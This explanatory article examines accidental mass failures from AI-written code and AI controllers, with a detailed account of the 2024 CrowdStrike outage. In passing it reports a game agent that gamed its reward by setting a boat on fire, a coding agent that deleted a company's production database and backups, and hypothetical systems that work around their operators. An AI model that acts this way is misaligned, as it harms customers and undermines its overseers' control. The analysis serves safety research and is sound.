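# Accidental mass failures from AI-written code and AI in control systems

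## What counts as an accidental AI failure, and how one fault becomes many

An accidental AI failure is unintended harm that occurs because an AI system, or software that an AI system wrote, did the wrong thing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write code that runs in banks, hospitals and phone networks. Other trained models read sensors and help set temperatures, valves and power flows. Both can fail in the same ways as other engineered systems, and some forecasters expect the first very large AI-linked loss to be an ordinary failure of this kind. Others think that AI is incidental to such failures, or that it contributes only indirectly, by increasing how quickly everyone changes their software. Judging between these views requires some terms from software engineering and the study of industrial disasters.

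### Accidents, attacks and unintended aims

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a hypothetical chemical plant where a trained model reads the sensors and reports when it is safe to open the exhaust vents. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the model keeps reporting "safe". The operators leave the vents open, and an unscheduled production run sends chlorine gas towards the city. This is an accident because nobody wanted the gas released and the software had no goal beyond the one its makers gave it.

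An attack involves an adversary. In one experiment described in the brief, researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs, and state-of-the-art vision systems ignored the signs. Misalignment is a separate category, in which the system pursues an aim its makers did not intend. The makers of a program that steered a boat in a video game wanted it to play well but rewarded it for points, and it learned to set the boat on fire because doing so earned points.

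The border between accident and misalignment is blurry. Arnold and Toner count the boat among accidents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mistakes from misalignment so that the risks in each group share remedies. According to the paper, mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Whether those remedies would work is a reasonable test of whether a case is an accident. If a control program wears out turbines because nobody put wear into its objective, engineers can add the missing term and test again, so the case belongs with accidents. A capable system that works around its operators to keep pursuing its own aim does not, because it may behave well in testing and differently afterwards.

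An accident can still be someone's fault. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that negligent harm is not accidental. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is more convenient because the facts about negligence usually come out late or never. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases from the public AI Incident Database, treats intent as a spectrum with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

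Some harms from AI involve neither misuse nor malfunction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of AI destabilizing nuclear deterrence. If AI causes outages by making everyone rush, those outages partly belong in this category.

### Two routes to an accident

AI can lead to an accident in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a program, people put it into use, and it fails months later, when no AI is running. AI-written code means code or configuration (the settings that tell programs how to behave) that came mainly from a language model, whether or not a person reviewed it. In the second, a trained model is running when the harm happens. A machine-learning controller is a trained model whose output sets valve positions, temperatures, power flows or other physical quantities, directly or through an operator. The model in the chemical plant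 counts as one, although people operated the vents.

A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs commands and changes live systems with little step-by-step instruction. It can do harm while it is running, for example by deleting a customer database, or long after it has finished, when a faulty line it wrote causes a failure.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure require different evidence. To show that a controller erred, an investigator needs the sensor readings it received, the version in service, its output and a record of what the valves then did. Estimating how common such accidents could become requires knowing how many plants and grids let a trained model control any setting. AI-written code is an ordinary program, and a language model's bug can look just like an engineer's, so the investigator needs provenance, the record of who or what wrote the code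 and who approved it. Even a complete record can show only whether AI wrote the faulty code in that case. To judge whether AI made the failure more likely, the investigator also needs to know how often people doing the same work write the same sort of bug.

Incident databases are better suited to recording failures of AI controllers than failures of AI-written code. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the AI system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. A controller that opened the wrong valve easily meets this test. A payment program that failed months after a model wrote it meets the test only on a generous reading, and only if someone kept a record that a model wrote it. The AI Incident Database also depends on journalists for its reports, so a shortage of AI-written code failures in it would be weak evidence that they are rare.

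### How a running model goes wrong

Arnold and Toner sort the failures of running systems into three kinds and illustrate them with invented scenarios, most of which borrow from real incidents. The first kind is a failure of robustness, in which unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In their scenario, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of electricity into a public feed. A utility's software, which starts and stops power stations according to predicted profit, shuts down several within seconds, and the region loses power.

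Specification fails when a system works towards something subtly different from what its owners want. A year later, the same utility has a filter for bad data. During a heat wave, its software makes large profits by ramping the turbines up and down to exploit price differences. But the algorithm doesn't account for wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines break.

An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation. For example, on New Year's Day an ambulance-routing model starts sending calls from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the model's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

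Trained models differ most from older automation in how hard it is to verify their behaviour. Engineers could test many older controllers exhaustively, or use mathematical analysis to set bounds on their behaviour. A modern model performs millions or billions of calculations for every action, which creates far too many possibilities to test. Checking a sample of its decisions gives confidence about its average behaviour but very little about extremes. AI-written code is easier to check because a person can read it and run it like any other program. None of the brief's scenarios depends on AI-written code, so applying its risk factors (competitive pressure, system complexity, speed beyond human intervention, untrained or distracted users, many copies of one model) to such code requires a separate argument.

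Hazardous plants can also have a safety instrumented system, which is simple equipment separate from the main controller. It shuts a process down when a reading passes a limit, whatever the controller is doing. In the chlorine scenario, a gas detector wired straight to a shutdown switch could have stopped the production run, provided the storm had not damaged the detector.

### How software reaches its users

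Most professional software goes through the same few steps, though small teams skip some of them. A person or a language model writes a change, a colleague reviews it, and automated tests run the new version against cases with known answers. The team then releases it, ideally through a staged rollout, in which a small share of machines get the new version first and the rest get it only if those machines stay healthy. If trouble appears, the team rolls back to the previous version.

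Faults get through at every step. The writer may produce a correct program for the wrong job. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander that way, although the legs, engines and software all met their requirements. As expected, the landing legs gave off spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had taken such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the craft fell.

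A reviewer usually looks at the changed lines and may never see how they interact with the rest of the code. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and if one language model wrote both the code and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

A staged rollout catches only the faults that appear on the first machines updated. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a driverless-taxi company sends its whole fleet an update that makes the cars brake when they detect a face. The cars start stopping short beside buses that carry Bruce Springsteen's face on a concert advertisement, causing thousands of collisions. A staged rollout would have limited the damage if buses in the first city carried the advertisement, but otherwise the update would have appeared to work.

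Rollback works only if the machine can still start and accept instructions, which many Windows computers could not do during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Restoring the old program also does not recover data that the new one destroyed.

Patches, which are software changes that remove a bug or a vulnerability, tend to move through these steps faster than other changes. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Once attackers may know of one, each day spent carefully testing the patch leaves systems exposed for longer, so the time for review and staging shrinks.

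### From one fault to many

A latent defect is a fault in a released system that does no harm until particular conditions arise, which may take years. For example, a billing program that miscounts the days in leap years could work normally until 29 February and then reject every invoice.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, compared dormant faults to pathogens that stay in the body until stress or another outside factor causes disease. He argued that accidents in well-defended systems need several factors to combine, each necessary but none sufficient. His figures came from nuclear power, where an industry institute had traced 180 reported events from 1983–84 to 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of these causes, and most came from maintenance or managers' decisions. Reason also argued that accidents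 become more likely as the number of dormant faults grows. The volume of AI-written code therefore matters as well as its defect rate, because a company that doubles its output at the same defect rate also doubles the number of dormant faults.

If a thousand companies use the same billing program, a leap-day bug can stop all of them from invoicing on the same day, even though their systems aren't connected. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at about the same time because they share a cause. Backup equipment gives little protection if it shares that cause. The Challenger space shuttle had redundant O-rings, but Leveson and colleagues point out that when the primary ring failed, it caused the secondary one to fail. The existence of the backup had also helped to persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was safe.

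A cascading failure, by contrast, spreads through connected parts, as each one that fails overloads or disables the next. For example, when one power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and the most heavily loaded of those can trip too. Spare capacity and the ability to disconnect a part help limit this spread, while variety among systems protects against failures with a shared cause. Both kinds of failure can happen together, as when one bug takes down many payment services and their traffic overloads the services that were still working.

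### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of care will prevent every serious accident in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, processes run in a fixed order with little slack, so there is no time to stop and think. Perrow placed nuclear and chemical plants among the systems that have both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and people can understand its failures even when they cannot stop them.

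His model case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four failures coincided, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Extra safeguards don't fully solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact.

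Maas (2018), as summarised in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), extends this to AI because the systems are opaque and interact fast, and their designers balance conflicting objectives while competing with one another. Google DeepMind's paper rates severe harm from AI mistakes as significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Perrow's theory holds that system accidents are inevitable but rare. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts them with the far more frequent, preventable accidents in which a component fails, and it classes even Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger as preventable. Good testing could thus prevent most AI accidents and still leave some that no test would have found.

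Researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that seldom fail, even though they might be expected to. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined a power utility's grid management, air traffic control and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months, yet performs dangerous work with very few errors. The researchers credit constant retraining and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flight operations if they see danger. The sailor does not need to ask a superior and is not penalised for being wrong.

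Leveson and colleagues criticise both camps. They argue that Perrow rated whole industries, when the risk depends on the design of each system. Nuclear weapons and airliners fall in his most dangerous class but have good safety records, while mining, which he rated low-risk, has a terrible one. The reliability researchers picked organisations for their success, and those organisations had rare advantages, above all slow-changing technology that staff understood almost completely. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. The sailor on the deck is only allowed to stop operations, which is nearly always safe there, so he doesn't need to understand the whole system.

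This criticism seems right, and it matters for software because the carriers and control rooms relied on stable, familiar technology, which engineers don't have when coding agents rewrite a system every week. Engineers can still control coupling, though. They can loosen it with a staged rollout, and a company can give its most junior engineer the power to stop a release, much like the sailor's.

### How large is large

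A large loss means at least $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths from one incident. Catastrophic scale means at least 10,000 deaths from one failure. Both thresholds are choices, and laws and forecasters use different ones. *Accidents, Normal* defines catastrophic potential as "killing hundreds with one blow". It estimates that the gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed 4,000 to 10,000 people. That makes Bhopal a large loss, but it reaches catastrophic scale only at the top of the range. If the threshold were 1,000 deaths, it would be catastrophic even at the low estimate.

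## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a correlated failure, because the affected airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres had little in common except that they used the same security product. It cost well over $1 billion, the threshold for a large loss. Nobody has shown that AI-written code played any part. The case is still relevant to AI accidents because a fault written by a language model would be distributed through the same kind of update system and be subject to the same kind of safeguards.

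### A form with one field too many

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updates the program on each machine, called the sensor, in two ways. The first is to release a new version of the sensor, which contains program code and machine-learning models. Engineers test each new version and run it on CrowdStrike's own computers, then release it to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is to send out channel files containing Rapid Response Content, which are settings that tell the sensor what new attack behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike used these settings to keep up with attackers and sent them out without a staged rollout.

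The fault began in the slower and more careful of these routes. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which contained a new template type. A template type is in effect a blank form that engineers fill in to describe the behaviour they want the sensor to catch. This one dealt with named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file defining the form listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. An engineer could therefore tell the sensor to check a value it did not have.

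For nearly five months this did no harm, because engineers had always filled the last field, the 21st, with a wildcard. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in that field. A stress test on 5 March also passed. CrowdStrike released the first completed form to customers that day and three more in April, all without trouble. The company later listed those successes among its reasons for trusting the July update, although none of them had tested the faulty part.

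On 19 July the engineers released two more completed forms. These were meant to catch named pipes that attackers' common tools had recently begun to use, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. One had a specific value in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new channel file against the form's definition, which listed 21 fields, so the file passed. CrowdStrike did not yet require its engineers to test every new completed form in the real sensor before release. If they had loaded this one on a single Windows test machine, the machine would very probably have crashed.

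CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the failure as a sensor that expected 20 fields receiving an update that provided 21. The July file matched its definition, although this wording makes it sound malformed. The older mistake, in the sensor, was a textbook latent defect. CrowdStrike blamed a combination of the mismatched count, a missing safety check in the sensor and the lack of a test without wildcards. This combination fits Reason's account of how well-defended systems fail.

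### Why the computers would not restart

The sensor held its 20 values as a list of memory addresses, each leading to a piece of text. When the new file called for a 21st value, the sensor took whatever lay in memory just after the end of the list and treated it as another address. The code checked that this address wasn't zero, which it wasn't, so the sensor tried to read from it, but the address was invalid. Programmers call reading past the end of a list an out-of-bounds read, and the usual protection is a short check that the requested position is within the list. CrowdStrike added such a check six days later.

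In an ordinary program, a mistake like this crashes only that program. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. Windows cannot safely continue after an invalid read there, so it halts the whole machine and shows a blue screen. Security companies accept this risk because a program in the kernel can monitor every file and process and block malicious ones before they act.

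CrowdStrike also has Windows load its kernel driver early in startup, so that the sensor is running before any malware starts. This precaution caused the reboot loop because the channel file was now on the computer's disk. Each time the machine restarted, Windows loaded the driver, the driver read the file, and the next notification about a named pipe crashed the machine again.

CrowdStrike had released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file but did little for the others, since a computer that crashes during startup usually has no time to download a correction. Someone generally had to start each affected machine in a stripped-down recovery mode and delete the file, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder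 lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, and some companies took weeks to recover fully.

By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of the number before the update, by CrowdStrike's count. That count included sensors on machines that never crashed, so the recovery rate among machines that did crash could have been somewhat lower.

### What the airlines lost

Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and put its cost at over $500 million, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Fortune (2024) described the sum as lost revenue plus extra costs. United Airlines received the same update but was disrupted much less. In a lawsuit against one of its insurers, United reported more than 1,600 cancelled flights, more than 200,000 stranded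 passengers and a covered loss of $113.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

Delta's and United's claims both come to roughly $71,000 per cancelled flight. The match gives Delta's figure some credibility, though it may be partly luck. Both airlines had money at stake when they produced their numbers, and United's covers only what its insurance policy counts as a loss. Neither figure includes what passengers lost, such as three days' wages or the chance to attend a funeral. Some of the revenue Delta lost must have gone to other airlines, so that portion wasn't a loss to the economy.

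The United case also shows why insurance payouts are a poor guide to the size of an outage. United had to cover the first $50 million itself, which left at most about $64 million of its loss for insurers. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that one insurer, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share and told the court that third parties had already compensated United in full.

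### Hospitals, and the question of deaths

The outage affected hospitals unevenly. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said on the day that some had noticed little or nothing, while others were delaying or cancelling procedures or diverting patients (Healthcare Brew, 2024). Some hospitals also had trouble because emergency call centres were down, so the damage went beyond the organisations whose own machines had crashed. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper records, according to a later Healthcare Brew report.

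The best attempt at a national count is a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by researchers at the University of California San Diego, who checked from the outside which of the hospitals' internet-facing services had stopped working normally. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (about a third) had a detectable disruption, according to Digital Health Insights. The researchers found 1,098 disrupted services in all. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that 239 of these were patient-facing, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. More than half were in none of those groups.

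This method can overcount or undercount disruptions. A service can go down for reasons unrelated to CrowdStrike, and an outside observer may not be able to tell the difference. A hospital could also lose thousands of computers and still appear unaffected, because a blue screen on a nurse's workstation can't be seen from the internet. The study is good evidence that the disruption was widespread, but it can't show how badly any particular hospital was affected.

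It also did not measure what happened to patients. No death seems to have been publicly attributed to the outage, but nobody seems to have searched for deaths systematically. Passengers have claimed physical injuries and stress from being stranded (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). It would be surprising if diverted ambulances and disrupted emergency lines had harmed nobody. But detecting a few extra deaths would require comparing patients' outcomes across many hospitals, and a delayed operation may cause harm months later. On the evidence so far, the outage was nowhere near catastrophic in scale.

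### The total, and who paid it

The most widely quoted estimate of losses from the outage is $5.4 billion. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, produced this figure for direct losses at US Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Digital Health Insights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500, with close to $2 billion for healthcare. Both estimates exclude small businesses, public bodies and other companies outside the Fortune 500, although the first reports of trouble came from Australia. Both also come from models, which can count sales as lost that companies later recover. The worldwide total could easily be higher than $5.4 billion, but nobody has established it.

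CrowdStrike's shares fell by 32 per cent in 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). It would be wrong to add this to the outage's damage, because the shares fell when investors lowered their expectations of the company's future earnings, partly because they expected it to lose business to competitors.

Customers have so far borne most of the cost of CrowdStrike's mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report it filed in March 2026, the company recorded expenses from the outage of $60.1 million in that financial year and $117.7 million in the next, after expected insurance payments. The total is about 3 per cent of the $5.4 billion estimate. It excludes the cost of the special deals CrowdStrike offered to keep its customers, and Delta could still win a large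 award.

No court has yet decided whether the mistake was negligent. Delta sued in October 2024, claiming CrowdStrike had released the update with almost no testing and without staging it, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer has put its liability at less than $10 million and asked why other airlines recovered so much faster. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta's outdated systems and say Delta turned down offers of help. In March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and in June AJC reported that they were suing each other and that blame was still unsettled.

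Both companies could be largely right. The update explains why Delta's computers crashed, and the state of Delta's systems may explain why it cancelled more than four times as many flights as United. If so, the supplier's bug determined how many machines failed, and each customer's preparations strongly affected how long the failure lasted.

The other lawsuits have produced little evidence about the cause, and what the public knows about the mechanism still comes mostly from CrowdStrike. The company's shareholders alleged, citing former employees, that it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, so the court never tested whether the allegation was true. CrowdStrike's account describes several kinds of test, all of which missed the fault. Pitman had also dismissed a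 suit by airline passengers, ruling that a federal law deregulating airlines overrides their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Curley (2026) reports in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* that the passengers lost on appeal and that one of them has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

### Why the failure spread, and where it stopped

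Microsoft estimated that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. A failure that size can do so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers include large organisations that other people depend on to fly, get paid or call an ambulance.

Unconnected companies failed together because they shared a supplier. The failure was severe because the sensor ran in the kernel. If it had run as an ordinary program, the same bug would have left the computers working with less protection. CrowdStrike also released the file to everyone at once, so the first crashes came too late to serve as a warning to others.

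Several things limited the damage. The file affected only Windows machines with sensor version 7.11 or later that were online during the 78 minutes. The timing probably helped too, because although it was early afternoon in Sydney, it was just after midnight in New York, when many office computers were off. The fault was also easy to identify because it crashed machines almost immediately, whereas a bug that slowly corrupted customer records would have been harder to notice. Repairing a machine meant deleting one file.

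CrowdStrike could have limited the damage much further with a staged rollout. Suppose it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, and had stopped there. Then

8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000

machines would have crashed, and the other 8,415,000 would have kept running. If losses fell in the same proportion, the $5.4 billion would become $54 million, which is well below the threshold for a large loss.

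The calculation assumes that the first group of machines resembles the rest, which is plausible here because they all ran the same sensor code. It also assumes that the fault appears before the next group gets the file, as this fault did, and that CrowdStrike notices the crashes and holds back the release. In the actual outage, about 109,000 machines crashed per minute on average. At that rate, the first 85,000 would have crashed in less than a minute, too fast for an engineer to react. The release system therefore has to hold the file back by default until a person or an automatic check confirms that the first machines are healthy.

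The 8.5 million also includes only machines that were online during a short period. One per cent of all machines running the vulnerable sensor would be more than one per cent of 8.5 million, and a longer first stage would reach more of those machines. But CrowdStrike could have started with its own computers, as it already did for new sensor versions, and perhaps no customer would have noticed anything.

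The assumption about losses is the weakest. The computers that crashed at Mass General Brigham and the servers that Delta reset by hand total 85,000, the same size as the first group. If the first group had consisted of those machines, a hospital system and an airline would still have been in serious trouble. A sensible first stage would include a few machines from each of many customers and leave critical ones until later.

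However, staging did not catch the original mistake. CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor in stages in February, and the early adopters' machines kept working because no file yet used the 21st field. Staging can still catch the later change that triggers such a defect, but CrowdStrike staged only its code, not its configuration updates.

### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike now releases channel files in stages, with a waiting period between groups of machines, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. It corrected the number of values the sensor supplies to 21 and made its build tools check that this number matches the definition. New tests use a non-wildcard value in every field, and engineers must test every completed form before release. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, which is one of the few checks on its account of events.

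These remedies overlap, which is sensible. The corrected count removes this bug, while the check on the end of the list turns similar bugs into harmless errors. Only staged release also protects against kinds of mistake nobody has thought of yet.

CrowdStrike's sensor still uses the kernel. In August 2024 the company wrote that significant work remained before Windows could support a strong security product without a kernel driver. Microsoft has since started giving security companies a way to run more of their software outside the kernel. It has also added a recovery feature that lets a computer connect to the internet and download a repair when Windows cannot start. If the feature works at scale, it should shorten the most expensive part of an outage like this one, when technicians had to visit computers one at a time.

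Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. It made a small change to a configuration file for its bot-detection system, and the file grew larger than expected, spread across the company's network and caused crashes. Computer Weekly called it Cloudflare's worst outage in six years. As with CrowdStrike, the company had changed a configuration file rather than a program, and the change reached a very large system before anyone could stop it.

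### Whether AI had any part in it

According to CrowdStrike, its detection engineers wrote the matching rules in the channel file, and those rules are separate from the machine-learning models on the Falcon sensor. By that account, the outage was not an AI failure. No model misjudged a threat, and the machines would have crashed in the same way if the sensor had contained no AI.

CrowdStrike has not published details of how the mismatched code from February was written, and by early 2024 many programmers were using language models to help them write code. The public record therefore doesn't rule out that AI wrote some of it, but contains no evidence that it did. Programmers also made these kinds of mistakes, such as miscounting fields and forgetting to check the ends of lists, decades before language models existed.

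## The prediction that an engineering failure will come first

Several forecasters expect a failure at least as large as the CrowdStrike outage, but with AI playing the decisive part. In their scenarios, somebody changes a setting or releases an update, an AI system does the wrong thing, and the damage spreads before anyone can stop it.

### Who makes the prediction

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to businesses, makes the boldest version of this prediction. In February it predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction concerns "cyber physical systems", Gartner's term for engineered systems that sense and act on the physical world, from industrial controls to drones.

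Gartner's example is a power grid. Generation and consumption have to match from moment to moment, and Gartner says modern networks rely on AI to balance them. A badly configured model could mistake ordinary demand for instability. It might then isolate part of the grid or shed load (deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied). These are normal emergency measures, but here they would cut power to whole regions or countries when there was no emergency. The example depends on the model being able to take such steps without an operator's agreement, and it doesn't show how often grids allow that.

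Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, thinks the next great infrastructure failure may come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier slip of this kind, a missing hyphen in guidance code that caused NASA to lose Mariner 1, an $80 million spacecraft bound for Venus. Voster argues that AI makes such slips more dangerous because even a model's developers can't always predict how a small configuration change will affect its behaviour.

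Gartner's prediction is more useful as a clear scenario than as a forecast. The press release gives no probability or method. It also does not specify how many people must lose service or for how long, so a short regional blackout might or might not count. Gartner also has a commercial interest, since the release directs clients to its own research on the subject.

The prediction is also narrow, because it covers machine-learning controllers and has little to do with AI-written code. In Voster's version, a person may make the initial mistake. If an engineer causes a blackout by typing the wrong number into a model's settings, many people will blame the engineer.

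Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, suggests that AI could fail spectacularly through a deadly software update for self-driving cars or a bad decision that brings down a major company, according to Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. He blames commercial pressure, which pushes companies to release a promising technology before they have tested it as rigorously as one would like. He compares such a failure to the 1937 crash of the Hindenburg, a German airship, which ended public interest in airships. But Futurism reports that his main concern is the safety flaws of chatbots, so he only partly supports the view that an engineering failure will come first.

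The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, is the best evidence that informed people take this possibility seriously. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert answered 62 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) 70 per cent, while the general public put it at 35 per cent. The experts and superforecasters most commonly expected such an event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

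Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. For the median expert this implies roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

or about one chance in six by 2031. (Multiplying two medians is only a rough guide.) The bar for damage is high, at more than 18 times the most quoted estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, so a similar outage would count only if it killed 50 people. The survey supports the claim that an engineering failure is a leading candidate. It doesn't show that such a failure will come first, because cyberattacks share the top of the list.

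### The argument behind it

The case for the prediction has five premises, and each leads to a different dispute:

1. AI writes a growing share of the world's code. Critics reply that AI is then bound to have written some of the faulty code in many outages, which doesn't make it the cause. People also disagree about whether AI-written code has more defects.
2. The capacity to review code does not grow with it. Those who blame rushed patches accept that checking is too thin, but they think the haste does the damage, whoever wrote the code.
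3. Trained models are gaining control of physical equipment. The disputes here are over how much control they have, what failed control software has done in the past, and whether such a failure could kill thousands.
4. Many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. CrowdStrike showed how one supplier's bug spreads, but not whether AI makes separate suppliers' code fail together.
5. An accident needs no malicious actor. Few people deny this, though with no attacker to identify, investigators may struggle to trace a failure to AI-written code.

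Suppose AI doubles the amount of code a software supplier releases while the number of reviewers stays the same. Latent defects could more than double, even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do, because reviewers would have half as much time for each change. The supplier would pass those defects on to all its customers, and people may be hurt if some customers use the software to run chemical plants.

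The first premise also supports the critics' argument. If AI writes half of all code and makes errors at the same rate as people, it will have written about half of the faulty lines. AI-written code will then be involved in many failures, whether or not it made any of them more likely.

In April 2026 a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). No attacker was involved, but the outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records. AI generated the OECD's summary, so some details may be wrong. The loss was small, but the same mistake could cause a large one at a company that holds records for thousands of other businesses.

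The five premises don't show that an accident will come before an attack. An accident can happen during ordinary work, while an attacker needs skill, a motive and an opportunity. But attackers choose targets where they can do a lot of damage, and most accidents happen somewhere less important. The premises don't show how to weigh these considerations, so the claim that an accident will come first is the weakest part of the prediction.

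Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) go further, arguing in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe comes from an AI system's competence rather than its incompetence. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a utility's energy grid. An agent that acted at random might cause minor problems, but getting a change accepted would itself take considerable skill. The danger arises when a very capable agent pursues a flawed target, such as a score based on the number of outages and simulation test results.

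Their model gives this a precise meaning. The baseline, V₀, is the best expected result from an agent whose behaviour contains no information about its surroundings or its designers' wishes. For the grid, this is the value of running it as people do now. Performance is catastrophic when the agent's expected result falls below a safety threshold V†, where

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀.

Here V̄ is the expected result when a very capable agent pursues the best goal anyone could choose without information about the designers' wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. The argument is about cases where V̄ is far below V₀, because remaking the world to suit an arbitrary goal would ruin most of what people value.

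The argument is probably right that random behaviour is fairly safe, but real coding agents don't behave at random. An agent can be good enough to get its changes accepted and still make serious mistakes, as CrowdStrike's engineers did. The definition also concerns expected results, so an agent that improved the grid on average could have an expected result above V₀ and still black out a country once. The argument therefore matters more for disasters that would make the world much worse overall than for the first billion-dollar accident.

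### Other candidates for the first disaster

Sean Goedecke is an engineer at GitHub, a company that hosts code and sells coding tools. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (June 2025), he noted that the first mass-casualty railway disaster came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first airline disaster 11 years after the first passenger flight. The possibilities he considered for language models included a mass shooting by someone a chatbot had encouraged and bad AI advice that influences public policy.

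He doubted that people would blame AI for either. He thought language models were not persuasive enough to turn just anybody into a killer, and a government that acts on bad advice is arguably responsible for the result. He thought an AI agent was a more likely cause, because an agent can act without a person carrying out each step. He imagined an AI-powered version of Robodebt, the scandal in which the Australian government badly automated the recovery of welfare debts, wrongly pursued large numbers of people and drove some to suicide. An agent might harass debtors, deny medical coverage or evict tenants on a similar scale.

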